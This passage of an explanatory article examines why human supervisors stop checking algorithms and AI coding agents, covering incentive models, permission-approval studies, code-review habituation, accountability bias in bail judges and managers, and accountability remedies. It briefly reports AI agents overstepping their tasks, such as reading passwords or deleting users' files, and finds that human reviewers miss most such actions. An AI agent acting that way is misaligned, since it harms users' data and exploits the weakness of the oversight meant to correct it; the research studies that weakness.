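Dell'Acqua explains his prediction with a model in which a recruiter studies an application only if the chance that the AI is wrong outweighs the effort of looking. The recruiter therefore studies fewer applications as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School ask what an employer would have to pay to make people look anyway, and call their answer the human-AI contracting paradox.

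Suppose that checking a case takes effort that a supervisor values at 10 cents, and that checking catches 60% of the algorithm's errors. Her employer can't see whether she checks, so it pays her a bonus for each decision that turns out to be right. Let *p* be the algorithm's error rate.

1. If she approves the output without checking, she earns the bonus with probability 1 − *p*.
2. If she checks, she also earns it in 60% of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, so the probability rises by 0.6*p*.
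3. Checking therefore pays only if 0.6*p* times the bonus is at least 10 cents.

| Algorithm's error rate | Smallest bonus per right decision that makes checking pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.67 |
| 1% | $16.67 |
| 0.1% | $166.67 |

The employer also has to pay this bonus in almost every case, because nearly all decisions are right whether or not the supervisor checked them. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer would pay about $167 per case to get 10 cents' worth of effort.

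Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, in which the supervisor can choose any level of effort. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right decisions, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Under any other payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final decisions, including spot checks, thresholds and comparisons with colleagues, the required pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The proven minimum growth for these rules is slower, in line with the logarithm of 1/*p* for a supervisor who doesn't mind risk.

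Much of the expense comes from rewarding the supervisor for the algorithm's successes. An employer that could recognise each error she caught could pay for those alone, and its average cost would stay near 10 cents a case. But the cost of each caught error would still rise from $1.67 to $16.67 to $166.67 as the error rate fell, because she would have to check more correct outputs to find it. That may be too much to pay to catch a wrongly priced advertisement, but the harm of a missed cancer clearly justifies it.

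According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm that faces these costs may limit its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Many organisations may instead keep the supervisor on a fixed salary and assume that she checks, although the model predicts that she won't.

Real supervisors differ somewhat from those in the model. A nurse may check a dose because she cares about the patient, and people also worry about their reputations. Supervisors don't usually know the true error rate either, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's ability affect their effort. The model is best read as describing how strong the temptation to skip the check becomes. Employers can learn from it that the temptation grows even if the supervisor is neither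 lazy nor biased.

### People who supervise AI agents

Software developers now face this temptation many times a day. An AI coding agent writes code and takes actions on the user's computer, such as running commands or deleting files, often after asking permission. Studies of these users have generally not varied the agent's accuracy, but they do show how people check an agent whose requests are mostly harmless, and how their checking changes with experience.

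Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the Spanish police, the acceptance rate alone proves little, because most requests are probably safe. The same users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

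The decline is what we would expect from complacency and the rarity of dangerous commands. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. All the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise how badly people do.

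Participants did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Those who reviewed each action approved 96 of the 238 actions in which the agent overstepped its task (40.3%). Others wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do, and saw a request only when their rules called for one. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw. Showing people fewer requests therefore doesn't guarantee that they will check each one more carefully. The two rates are not strictly comparable, though, because the rules also determined which actions those participants saw.

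More experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer of its actions by hand but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

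If that is right, these users still supervise, but they now watch the work as it happens instead of approving actions in advance. Watching can be a good way to stop an agent that has misunderstood a long task, but it comes too late when a command has already deleted the only copy of a file.

Reviewers of finished code also tend to approve more and comment less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The size of the submissions hardly changed, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell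 over the period.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. But the comments can't settle that, because if the agents' code improved during those seven months, reviewers would have found less to comment on, however carefully they read it. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that better code would make the rising approval rate rational. Reviewers were also far from rubber-stamping the code, since even the latest reviews approved only 42.4% of submissions.

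People can also check some of an agent's work carefully and neglect the rest. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, though they may have used agents more. Awareness of the danger was not enough to make them careful. Code review wouldn't necessarily reveal the harm, because an agent can read a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

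People have reasons besides trust in an accurate agent to approve its requests without checking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. The request can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Checking such a request more carefully would not help much unless the user opened the script and read it.

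### Does it matter if the algorithm is better than people?

Some researchers accept that people stop checking reliable systems but argue that this does little harm once a system is clearly better than a competent person. Hardly any driver monitors an automatic gearbox, and nobody thinks this is dangerous. On this view, the dangerous systems are those good enough to win people's trust that still make many errors. It follows that an organisation should not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions until it makes considerably fewer errors than the organisation's experts, and should then give the experts other parts of the work.

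The arithmetic supports this view when the improvement is large. With *a* as the algorithm's accuracy and *d* as the detection rate, the share of cases that end with an undetected error is:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose a welfare agency with 100,000 cases a year replaces a 90% accurate algorithm with a 99% accurate one, and the share of errors its supervisors catch drops from 60% to 10%.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
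|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors the supervisors correct | 6,000 | 100 |
| Undetected errors | 4,000 (4%) | 900 (0.9%) |

Human checking has nearly disappeared, yet 3,100 fewer people get a wrong decision. Even if the supervisors caught nothing, there would be 1,000 errors instead of 4,000. As long as the 99% figure is correct and supervisors don't overturn correct decisions, the agency will make fewer errors with the new algorithm than under the old arrangement, however little the supervisors check.

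A smaller improvement in accuracy does not guarantee fewer undetected errors. If the new algorithm is 95% accurate, supervisors must still catch at least 20% of its errors to match the old result. If they relax more than its accuracy justifies and catch only 10%, undetected errors rise from 4,000 to 4,500. In this example, undetected errors are certain to fall only if accuracy exceeds 96%, because the algorithm then makes fewer than 4,000 errors in total.

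The total also doesn't show how serious the 900 remaining errors are, or whether they fall mostly on one group, such as claimants with foreign employment records. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes overall could still make more mistakes that leave families without money for food.

Higher volume can also cancel the gain. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that in fields where errors do severe harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate, and that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If the agency used its cheap new algorithm to reassess claims more often and made 500,000 decisions a year, the 0.9% would amount to 4,500 undetected errors. More people would be wrongly treated than before, though whether that is worse overall depends on what the extra decisions achieve.

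The greatest risk is that the algorithm's accuracy falls below 99%. If a new benefit law changed which claims are valid and accuracy dropped to 90%, supervisors who still caught only 10% of errors would let through 9,000 wrong decisions a year, more than twice as many as under the old arrangement. Supervisors who had kept checking might have noticed the sudden rise in errors, but those who had learned to trust the algorithm would need time to become suspicious again, and longer to recover any skill they had lost.

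While the algorithm works well, removing supervisors from routine cases would save the agency money and might improve accuracy. Supervisors now correct only 100 decisions a year, and could easily change more than that from right to wrong. Without them, the agency would need another way to notice when the algorithm fails, and would have to stop telling claimants that a person will catch its mistakes.

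## What is accountability bias, and is overruling the algorithm riskier than following it?

A supervisor with accountability bias follows the algorithm because overruling it could bring her more blame, liability or paperwork. She may check an output carefully, conclude that it is probably wrong, and approve it anyway. In court data, recommendations appear to change judges' decisions in a way that fits this account. In two experiments, however, Americans did not blame a judge significantly more for wrongly overruling an algorithm than for wrongly following it.

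Suppose an algorithm gives a defendant a high risk score, the judge releases him anyway, and he attacks someone. The score is on file, and journalists and political opponents will ask why she ignored it. If the score had been low, she could have replied that she relied on the tool the court gave her. Harry Surden, a legal scholar quoted in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy), argues that a judge is therefore safer adopting the recommendation, since "she can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification".

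People outside the courts describe the same worry. A school therapist told The New Yorker that he would be unlikely to go against software that rated a pupil as a suicide risk, because he might be liable if he was wrong. Anciaux (2026) interviewed eight middle managers for a master's thesis, *Comment les managers intermédiaires évaluent-ils et construisent-ils leur confiance envers les recommandations*, and concluded that departing from an algorithm's recommendation exposes them more than following it does. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the same managers said they never follow recommendations automatically.

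A therapist with automation bias, by contrast, wouldn't suspect that the software's rating was wrong. Researchers could separate the two biases by asking supervisors in confidence what they think of each output and comparing the answers with their official decisions. If a benefits officer confirms a fraud flag on the form but tells the researcher it is wrong, automation bias doesn't explain her decision.

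### When does overruling pay?

A simple model shows how much doubt a supervisor can have and still follow the algorithm. She thinks an output is wrong with probability *p* and wants to minimize her expected blame. She gets 1 unit of blame if she follows a wrong output and 3 units if she overrides a right one. Every override also requires a written justification, which is as unpleasant for her as 0.2 units of blame.

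1. If she follows the output, her expected blame is *p*.
2. If she overrides it, her expected blame is 3(1 − *p*), plus 0.2 for the paperwork.
3. Overriding therefore pays only if *p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*) + 0.2, which means that *p* must exceed 0.8.

If she thinks there is a 70% chance the output is wrong, her expected loss is 0.7 if she follows it and 1.1 if she overrides it. She will therefore approve an output she believes is probably wrong.

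More generally, let *F* be the blame for following a wrong output, *V* the blame for overriding a right one, and *J* the cost of the justification. Overriding pays only if *p* exceeds:

(*V* + *J*) / (*F* + *V*)

| Situation | *F* | *V* | *J* | How sure she must be that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no paperwork | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, paperwork for overrides | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
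| Unequal blame, no paperwork | 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Unequal blame, paperwork for overrides | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 80% |

An organisation could remove the effect of the paperwork by requiring the same written reasons for following an output as for overriding it. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, recommend this for high-stakes psychiatric decisions, such as whether to admit or discharge a patient. The supervisor would have more forms to fill in, and in the model she would still have to be 75% sure before overriding an output, because the blame would remain unequal.

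The bias adds to the difficulty that high accuracy already creates. A supervisor who notices something odd in a file has to consider how much more often such oddities occur with wrong outputs than with right ones. The more accurate the algorithm, the stronger this evidence has to be, because the output is less likely to be wrong to begin with.

| Algorithm's accuracy | How many times more common the clue must be to make her 50% sure | To make her 80% sure |
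|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 36 |
| 99% | 99 | 396 |

At either level of accuracy, a supervisor who needs to be 80% sure that the algorithm is wrong before overruling it requires a clue four times as strong as a supervisor who needs to be 50% sure. With a 99% accurate algorithm, she would ignore some clues that should persuade her even after she allows for how rarely it is wrong.

Blame also depends on whether the supervisor raises or lowers the algorithm's rating. If a Spanish police officer lowers a high VioGén rating and the woman comes to harm, everyone can see the mistake and that he alone made it. If he raises a low rating and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the extra protection was unnecessary or prevented an attack. Fear of blame should therefore make officers quick to raise low ratings, which seems to conflict with how rarely they change ratings at all.

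One possible explanation, under the model, is that the officer has little to gain by raising a low rating if accepting it protects him from most of the blame. Even a small amount of paperwork can then outweigh that gain. If the blame is 0.2 for wrongly following the rating and 0.1 for wrongly overriding it, and the paperwork counts as 0.2, overriding never leaves him better off, even if he is certain that the rating is wrong. These numbers are invented, and a decent officer would also care about the woman. But the example shows that a supervisor may defer without much fear of punishment, simply because following is safe and avoids the nuisance of overriding.

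### Recommendations as defaults

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, developed a fuller model, in which the algorithm and the supervisor each know something that the other doesn't. A judge has to choose between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant before trial, and a risky one, such as releasing him. Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend. Without an algorithm, the judge should release a defendant if the probability that he will offend is no higher than:

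*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

McLaughlin and Spiess then treat the recommendation as a default that is costly to leave. If the algorithm recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant and he offends, she suffers an extra personal cost, Δ. Her threshold for release falls to:

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

If both mistakes carry a penalty of 1 and Δ is 2, a judge who would normally release defendants with up to a 50% risk will release only those with up to a 25% risk when the algorithm recommends jail. She now has to be 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong before overruling it, as in the row of the first table with unequal blame and no paperwork. If she also faces an extra penalty of 2 for wrongly jailing someone the algorithm would have released, she will follow recommendations to release when the risk is up to 75%. The extra penalties make her follow both kinds of recommendation more often, so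 she doesn't become consistently harsher or more lenient.

Institutions can make overruling the algorithm riskier for a judge than following it, for example if overrides trigger audits or public criticism. The judge's own psychology can also discourage overrides. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so if a judge treats the recommended action as her starting point, a mistake she makes by departing from it will hurt more than one she makes by following it. Some supervisors may therefore defer to the algorithm even where nobody would blame them.

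In the simplest example in the paper, the judge and the algorithm each hold half of the evidence. Each sees a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail if its own number is above one half. With the costs used above, the errors work out as follows:

| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 250 |
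| The algorithm alone | 250 |
| The judge with the recommendation, no extra cost | 125 |
| The judge with the recommendation, extra cost of 2 for a wrong release against it | 141 |

The extra penalty leads to 16 more mistakes, because the judge jails some people she had good reason to release. She still does much better with the algorithm than without it. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in some settings, a judge who fears going against recommendations makes worse decisions with them than she would with no algorithm at all. The harm tends to be greatest in uncertain cases, because a judge who knows a recommendation is wrong can override it without risking a mistake.

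If judges are too reluctant to overrule recommendations to jail, the designer can make the algorithm recommend jail less often, or program it to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Without a recommendation to overrule, a judge with a borderline case could use her own information freely, but she would lose the information the algorithm could have provided. Withholding uncertain recommendations also wouldn't prevent wrong recommendations made with high confidence, which may be the ones that most need a supervisor.

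### Bail judges in Kentucky

Courts usually introduce risk scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell whether judges respond to the information in the score or to the protection that a recommendation gives them. Kentucky introduced them separately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this separation to study about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013.

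Throughout this period, the state used a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. An official telephoned the judge, described the case, and could tell her whether the defendant's risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). She then took a few minutes to decide whether he had to post money to get out of jail. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate risk. The checklist and its thresholds stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

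Before the law, judges released 31% of defendants in the low and moderate groups without money bail. Albright estimates that the law raised this by 15 percentage points, or about half, compared with the high-risk group, for which there was no recommendation. The recommendation gave judges no information beyond the risk level, so it should have made no difference if they cared only about the information. But an increase is what we would expect if the recommendation reduced the blame for releasing someone who then offended.

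Albright also compared defendants just below the threshold for high risk with those just above it. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to release a defendant without money bail if the defendant had a score of 13 rather than 14. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of about 6.2 percentage points is large, since only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail.

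The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to information they had not used before. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright attributes an increase of 30–40% in lenient decisions near the threshold to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges should need little help from a checklist to see that these people are low risk.

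This is strong evidence that a recommendation affects judges beyond the information it contains, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. As Albright explained to Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" after such a law. But judges may also have felt obliged to respect what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to accept a default than to think of a reason for rejecting it. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright says more broadly that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover effort as well as blame. The court data don't record what judges thought of each defendant, so they can't show how often judges followed recommendations they believed were wrong.

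The judges also often departed from the recommendations. If 31% rose by 15 points, they still required money bail or ordered detention in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The two findings are compatible because defendants who can afford bail go home either way, so a change in bail conditions need not lead to an equal change in the number of people in jail.

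Albright describes two other studies with similar results. When the American immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, release rates fell by 50%, although they also changed the tool's predictions at the same time. An older study examined sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a calculation that officials sometimes get wrong. Judges gave longer sentences when a mistake made the recommendation too high and shorter ones when a mistake made it too low. But a judge who doesn't notice a miscalculation can't be following it out of fear, and automation bias could explain this result just as well.

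### Judges who face an election

A more direct test of blame compares the same judges when they have more to lose and when they have less. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who had to win competitive elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra detentions made little difference to how many defendants offended or missed their court dates, so the judges don't seem to have become better at recognising who was dangerous.

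An election doesn't change the algorithm or how often it is right, so fear of blame is a natural explanation. But judges who became harsher before an election would also follow more recommendations to detain. Albright cites earlier work by the same researchers in which judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest gave them no information about the person in front of them, but it may have reminded them that a bad release could hurt their careers. To separate fear of overruling the algorithm from fear of releasing anyone, researchers would also have to check whether judges are more likely to follow release recommendations before an election.

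### Whom does the public blame?

Ozer and colleagues tested whether people assign blame in the way that judges are supposed to fear. Respondents read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who later kills a pedestrian while driving drunk. Some read that the judge had decided without advice. Others read that the judge had agreed with an algorithm that recommended probation, or had overruled one that recommended prison. In other versions, the advice came from an experienced probation officer, or from the officer and the algorithm together.

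The first experiment combined two surveys with about 2,800 respondents in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge who followed the algorithm received about 0.09 more blame than the judge who decided alone, and the judge who overruled it received about 0.06 more. The difference between following and overruling was not significant, and its direction was the opposite of that expected under accountability bias. Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer also made no significant difference.

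These results surprised the researchers, so they repeated the main comparison with 1,423 new respondents. This time, respondents blamed neither judge significantly more than one who decided alone, and blame again did not differ significantly between the two. If *F* and *V* in the simple model are equal, a supervisor needs to be only 50% sure before she overrides, though any extra paperwork raises that threshold.

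The second experiment also suggests that the risk of overruling the algorithm depends on how much the public trusts experts. When the judge had overruled the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33% more than those with the least. Respondents with little trust in experts seem to have found it reasonable that she ignored the advice. Judges in different districts could therefore face different risks from the same override.

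When the judge had followed the algorithm, some respondents thought she should have relied more on her own judgement, and these respondents blamed her more. The researchers estimate that this opinion accounts for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm. That figure deserves little weight, because the overall effect was not significant in this experiment and the researchers warn that the analysis isn't very robust. The idea is still plausible, because a judge who says she did what the computer recommended may sound as if she is admitting that she didn't do her job.

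These experiments are good evidence of how ordinary people react to a short description of a mistake, but weaker evidence about the people whose reactions supervisors fear most. A benefits officer may worry mainly about her manager, and a doctor about a lawsuit. In a malpractice trial, the patient's lawyer would repeatedly remind the jury of the warning that the doctor ignored, but nobody did this with the respondents. The judge also let a dangerous man go in every version of the story, so the experiments can't show whether people would blame a judge for jailing someone against the algorithm's advice.

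The public can also get angry at an official for ignoring a risk score. Albright describes how Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. But they might have demanded the district attorney's removal even if the assessment had supported low bail, and one case can't show how much the score added to their anger.

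Supervisors act on the blame they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom said they practised defensively because of liability pressure. Less experienced psychiatrists were more likely to do so, and having faced a complaint was not the main difference between those who did and those who didn't. The survey suggests that doctors can fear liability without having faced a complaint, though it wasn't about algorithms. If judges are similarly mistaken about how the public assigns blame, they might follow an algorithm's recommendations to protect themselves even though doing so doesn't protect them.

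### Which choice is safer for a doctor?

The law doesn't yet settle whether European psychiatrists take a greater risk by following an algorithm or by overruling it. Madeira and colleagues argue that psychiatrists may feel exposed if they depart from a tool without recording why, and equally exposed if they follow it and a patient comes to harm. If a tool rates a patient's suicide risk as high, but his psychiatrist discharges him and he dies, a court may have to decide whether she used sound clinical judgement or negligently disregarded a warning. If the tool wrongly rates the risk as low and she relies on it, the court may ask why she didn't listen to the patient.

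She won't find a clear answer in EU law. The AI Act regulates how companies design and sell such systems, but it doesn't determine who must compensate a patient. The revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software, but many harms result from the way a hospital uses software that works as intended. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw no prospect of agreement. Whether a psychiatrist was negligent therefore still depends on each country's own law.

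This uncertainty makes the model's *F* and *V* hard to estimate. A psychiatrist who thinks both are high will want to protect herself whatever she decides, perhaps by practising defensive medicine and admitting patients who would have been safe at home. This may lead her to override an algorithm's low ratings more often than she should.

### Can managers hide behind an algorithm?

Managers can avoid blame only if someone or something else can take it, and they may doubt that a computer can. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine running a business that made walking frames. An adviser forecast the next year's sales, and each manager could adjust the forecast before setting production. The adviser was a marketing expert for some managers and an AI system for others. All the managers received the same, deliberately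 poor forecast.

The managers read that if their final figure was more than 10% off, the board would question their competence and demand a written explanation of at least 200 characters. Some managers were exempt from writing the explanation if they left the forecast unchanged, however wrong it turned out to be. This closely resembles a rule that requires reasons only for overrides.

| Adviser | Average adjustment without the waiver | Average adjustment with the waiver |
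|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| AI system | 5.2% | 6.0% |

When the forecast came from the human expert, the waiver worked as accountability bias would predict. Managers changed the poor forecast less, and their average error rose from 17.0% to 18.4%, although that rise could be due to chance. When it came from the AI system, the waiver made no clear difference to the adjustments and none to the errors. Aschauer and colleagues think managers were unsure whether their bosses would accept an AI system as a scapegoat. In line with this, managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI system adjusted its forecast less under the waiver (4.5%) than those who didn't (6.9%).

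The groups were small, with only 23 managers in one of them, and the difference between the expert and the AI system just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The punishment was also mild, since 200 characters is about two sentences. Even so, the result counts against the claim that people follow algorithms to share the blame, because these managers did so only with a human expert. But Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fildes and Goodwin in which forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments when they had to explain them in writing. Having to write an explanation may therefore discourage overrides even when people aren't trying to shift blame.

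In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested whether people hand unpleasant decisions to an algorithm. They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to predict how well a company's software engineers would perform. About half of the participants believed that the best engineers would be promoted, and the rest believed that the worst would lose their jobs. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were.

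If people want to avoid blame, we would expect them to use the algorithm more for dismissals than for promotions. They used it in 25% of dismissal cases and 21% of promotion cases, a difference that could easily be chance. Algorithm aversion after seeing it make mistakes had a much larger effect than any wish to pass on responsibility. Of those who had watched the algorithm in practice rounds, 15% used it, compared with 30% of those who hadn't.

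This is only weak evidence against accountability bias. The engineers were fictional, so nobody would lose a job or be angry with the participants. The participants also decided whether to use the algorithm before they saw its predictions for these engineers. A real manager who receives a list of names from the software faces a different choice, because she would have to explain a refusal to follow the list.

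### When following is the harder choice

Following the algorithm can sometimes be riskier for a supervisor than overruling it. A manager who gives an employee a low rating has to tell them and then keep working with them. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a fictional employee and let them choose whether to use an algorithm's score for customer relationships. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, about 60% of the managers used the algorithm when it advised a high rating, but only about 42% did when it advised a low one. Their reluctance was linked to worries about damaging the relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm was faulty.

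To include this pressure in the model, suppose that the manager loses 2 units of goodwill if she accepts a low rating, whether or not the rating is right. With *F* at 1, *V* at 3 and *J* at 0.2, she will now override the algorithm if she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that it is wrong, compared with 80% before. She will therefore reject some low ratings that she believes are probably right.

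The direction of the bias depends on who is affected and whether they can answer back. An angry employee in the next office, who can complain every day, can matter more to a manager than a senior manager who may never look at the file. A defendant in custody or a family whose benefits have stopped usually has much less power over the person who decided. Supervisors may therefore be most willing to pass on an algorithm's harsh outputs to people who can do little about them.

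Managers were no more likely to use a low rating when they could adjust the final score, but letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised the use of low ratings to 63%, about the same as for high ratings. The researchers think this helped managers understand how the algorithm reached its result. An understandable calculation may also be easier to defend to a disappointed employee. But managers can also choose weights that produce the rating they want, so greater use of the algorithm doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate.

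### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, often despite having had little control over what went wrong. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it. Detroit's police chief similarly shifted blame for a wrongful arrest from the face recognition system to the investigation.

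Elish's idea seems at first to contradict accountability bias, because following the machine doesn't protect the supervisor if people blame her for its errors. Ozer and colleagues' results fit Elish's idea better, since respondents blamed the judge at least as much when the algorithm had given her bad advice.

The two ideas can both be true, because a supervisor decides before she knows who will be blamed. She may follow an output because she expects doing so to protect her, and then discover that it doesn't. If her organisation makes her justify every override but never asks why she accepted an output, she will reasonably conclude that accepting is safe. But if an output she accepted causes a scandal, the organisation can point out that she had the authority to change it.

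A supervisor who knew this in advance would correct more of the errors she suspects. If *F* rises from 1 to 3 in the model, so that she gets as much blame for following a wrong output as for overriding a right one, she has to be only 53% sure that the output is wrong before overriding it is in her interest. She would still get the blame for errors she couldn't detect, such as a wrong output based on records she can't open.

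Madeira and colleagues propose dividing responsibility among developers, organisations and clinicians according to what each controlled and could have prevented. A hospital would answer for introducing a suicide-risk tool without testing it on its own patients or training its staff, and the developer would answer for poor design and validation. The psychiatrist would answer for her judgement of the patient, including whether she had good reasons to follow or overrule the tool.

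## Does making supervisors answerable make them check more carefully?

Several experiments have found that people who expect to answer for their work check an automated aid more and make fewer errors with it. Fear of blame can make a supervisor more likely to follow the algorithm, but if she may have to defend her approvals as well as her overrides, she also has a reason to examine the case herself.

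### Students who answered for their accuracy

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the main experiment. Students flew a simulated flight like the one in Skitka's NASA research, again with a fallible automated aid. The researchers made some students answerable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their responses, the speed of their responses or their work with the joystick. They did not make a further group answerable for anything.

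Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were held accountable for speed or the joystick task. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) attributes the improvement to more careful checking of the aid's recommendations. That makes sense, because students have to watch the gauges to respond accurately to an event the aid has missed, while students judged on the joystick task do best to leave the gauges to the aid. An agency that judges its staff by how many cases they close may therefore make them check less carefully.

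Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, imposed accountability on pilots in flight simulations and found no significant effect on their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, treat accountability as a remedy, but this link is weak support for that. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, and an airline can't make pilots conscientious by telling them they will be interviewed.

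In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two studies of accountability with automation, the 2000 experiment and one by Shah and Bliss. In the second, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who had to answer for their work. The result is encouraging, but even the better aid was wrong one time in five, so the study doesn't show whether accountability keeps people alert when errors are rare.

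Wilkins also tested whether these effects depended on a researcher standing nearby. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, which suggests that accountability can work without an authority figure in the room. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. These experiments were short, and a caseworker who has gone three years without having to explain an approval may stop expecting to.

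### What people answer for, and to whom

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". According to his 1999 review with Jennifer Lerner, accountability does make people think more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how the decision was made.

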